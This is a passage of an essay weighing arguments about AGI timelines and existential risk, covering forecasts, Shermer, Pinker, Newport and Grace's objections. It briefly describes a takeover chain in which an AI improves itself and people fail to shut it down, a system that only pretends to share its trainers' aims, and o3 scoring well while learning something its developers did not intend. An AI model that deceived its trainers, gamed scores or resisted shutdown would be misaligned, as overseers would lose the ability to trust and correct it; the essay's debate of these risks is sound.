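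Some of the rise may come from practice. The foundation suspected that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. On one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 had matched numbers to the right colours without being told the code. Developers could presumably generate practice games too, and being good at games doesn't show that a model can do a job. Even so, anyone who cited this test in March as proof that AGI was remote could no longer rely on it by November.

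Forecasters remain more cautious than the heads of the AI companies. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events, in 2047. Both dates are beyond Etzioni's 25-year horizon, which ends in 2041.

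The experts may be too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. A year later, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, was proved with the help of AI. A 60 per cent forecast allows for an early success, so the proof doesn't refute it, but the forecast did err on the side of caution.

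Individual forecasts have also shifted in both directions, so it would be rash to conclude much from any single year. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who research AI forecasts, moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that larger language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will not be nearly enough. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had written that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. He dismissed the idea that models will design their own successors as a trope dating from the 1960s. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper partly supports him, since language models without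 added reasoning methods still did poorly in 2026 on the foundation's puzzles from 2019. But researchers found those reasoning methods within about five years, so the need for new ideas does not show that AGI is far away.

A reader who works on the safety of superintelligence, but doubts that language models will lead to it, replied to Newport in a comment on an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He agreed that superintelligence was not coming within five years but could not see why that was a reason to stop discussing it. He added that Newport should say so if he thought it was impossible, like time travel. Dafoe and Russell made the same objection to Etzioni. Newport's later essay leaves open whether superintelligence is possible and does not answer the objection.

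### Time to build safeguards

Shermer was calm mainly because AI had developed more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks at every stage. He quoted Eric Schmidt of Google, who suggested that people would notice a machine getting out of hand and turn it off. Shermer also argued that disaster requires a long series of conditions. In the version he took from the engineer Alan Winfield, people must build human-level AI, it must come to understand itself fully, improve itself into a superintelligence and start to consume resources, and people must then fail to shut it down.

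The argument from a long chain of steps depends on the odds at each step, which Shermer did not estimate. If each of Winfield's five steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the probability of disaster is about 3 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about 33 per cent. Shermer also remarked that apocalyptic predictions have a success rate of zero, but the rate would be zero in any case, because nobody would be left to record a success.

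Pinker's better reason for trusting gradual progress was that engineers develop technology in increments, testing and adjusting it as they go. Deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the first half of the 20th century because governments and engineers learned from the statistics. But AI may not be like most technologies. Shermer argued in his longer article that most technologies progress incrementally, and Torres replied that AI, unlike cars, can build better versions of itself. Learning from accidents also works only if people survive them, which is why Dafoe and Russell emphasised that deploying a machine more intelligent than its makers might be irreversible.

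The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Scores on one test rose from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent or more in eight months, which leaves little time to design safeguards. But the Hugging Face incident did little damage and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, which is roughly how Pinker said societies learn.

Pinker also assumed that engineers would be careful, but Newport, a fellow sceptic, described OpenAI's experiments as reckless. In his account, the company added dangerous features to its agents, removed restrictions and ran them in poorly contained environments because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test. He expects more "cyber mayhem" than catastrophe, but he still wants outsiders to intervene. Kaplan also favours regulation, though he opposes a ban on superintelligence because no test distinguishes it from existing systems.

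Etzioni later proposed watching for signs that AGI was close, as miners watched canaries. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists fully self-driving cars and AI doctors among these signs. Newport counts cars that drive themselves through crowded city streets among existing AI systems, so at least one sign seems to be appearing. The forum post's writer added, in favour of gradualism, that people will have had to solve smaller safety problems by the time such cars and doctors are in use. Those solutions may not work for AGI, however.

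### Objections that do not depend on timing

Some of the best objections would stand even if AGI arrived next year. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument for existential risk, though Grace takes that risk seriously. One gap concerns the meaning of "goal". A machine that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal has a reason to control everything that might affect that goal. But a system can reliably push toward a result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. For example, a machine might try to make Walmart profitable as a person would, with forecasts and business plans, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Companies might well prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

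Grace imagined that demand might remain mostly for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a request into a picture. The market has since moved toward agents. This weakens Grace's objection but does not remove it, because these agents are still far from single-minded maximisers.

Grace also questioned whether imperfect values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of a machine's values could ruin the future. Grace replied that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a system trained on many photographs almost never does. A system that learns human values from examples might likewise get them slightly wrong and still be harmless. She acknowledged an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' aims. The o3 results are relevant here because they show that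 a model can learn something other than what its developers wanted and still get good scores.

Grace also doubted that intelligence alone brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the oceans, thanks to what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Chollet made the same point about culture, but Grace's conclusion is more careful. Her argument makes a sudden takeover by one clever machine seem less likely, but it is less reassuring about large groups of agents, because she guessed that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at working together.

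Even a selfish AI might not find conquest worth the effort. Grace wrote that she wanted some good romance in her life and that taking over the universe might help, but it would take far too much effort to be worth considering. Takeover would have to be enormously easier for an AI than for her before it became the obvious plan.

Her broadest objection was that the argument seems to prove too much. Corporations also have goals that differ from humanity's, abilities far beyond any individual's and a tendency to seek power, yet few people expect them to cause extinction. Someone could answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not intelligent or consistent enough. Grace replied that the case against AI must then include those differences explicitly. She concluded that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk a reasonable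 concern, but she did not see how anyone could think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.
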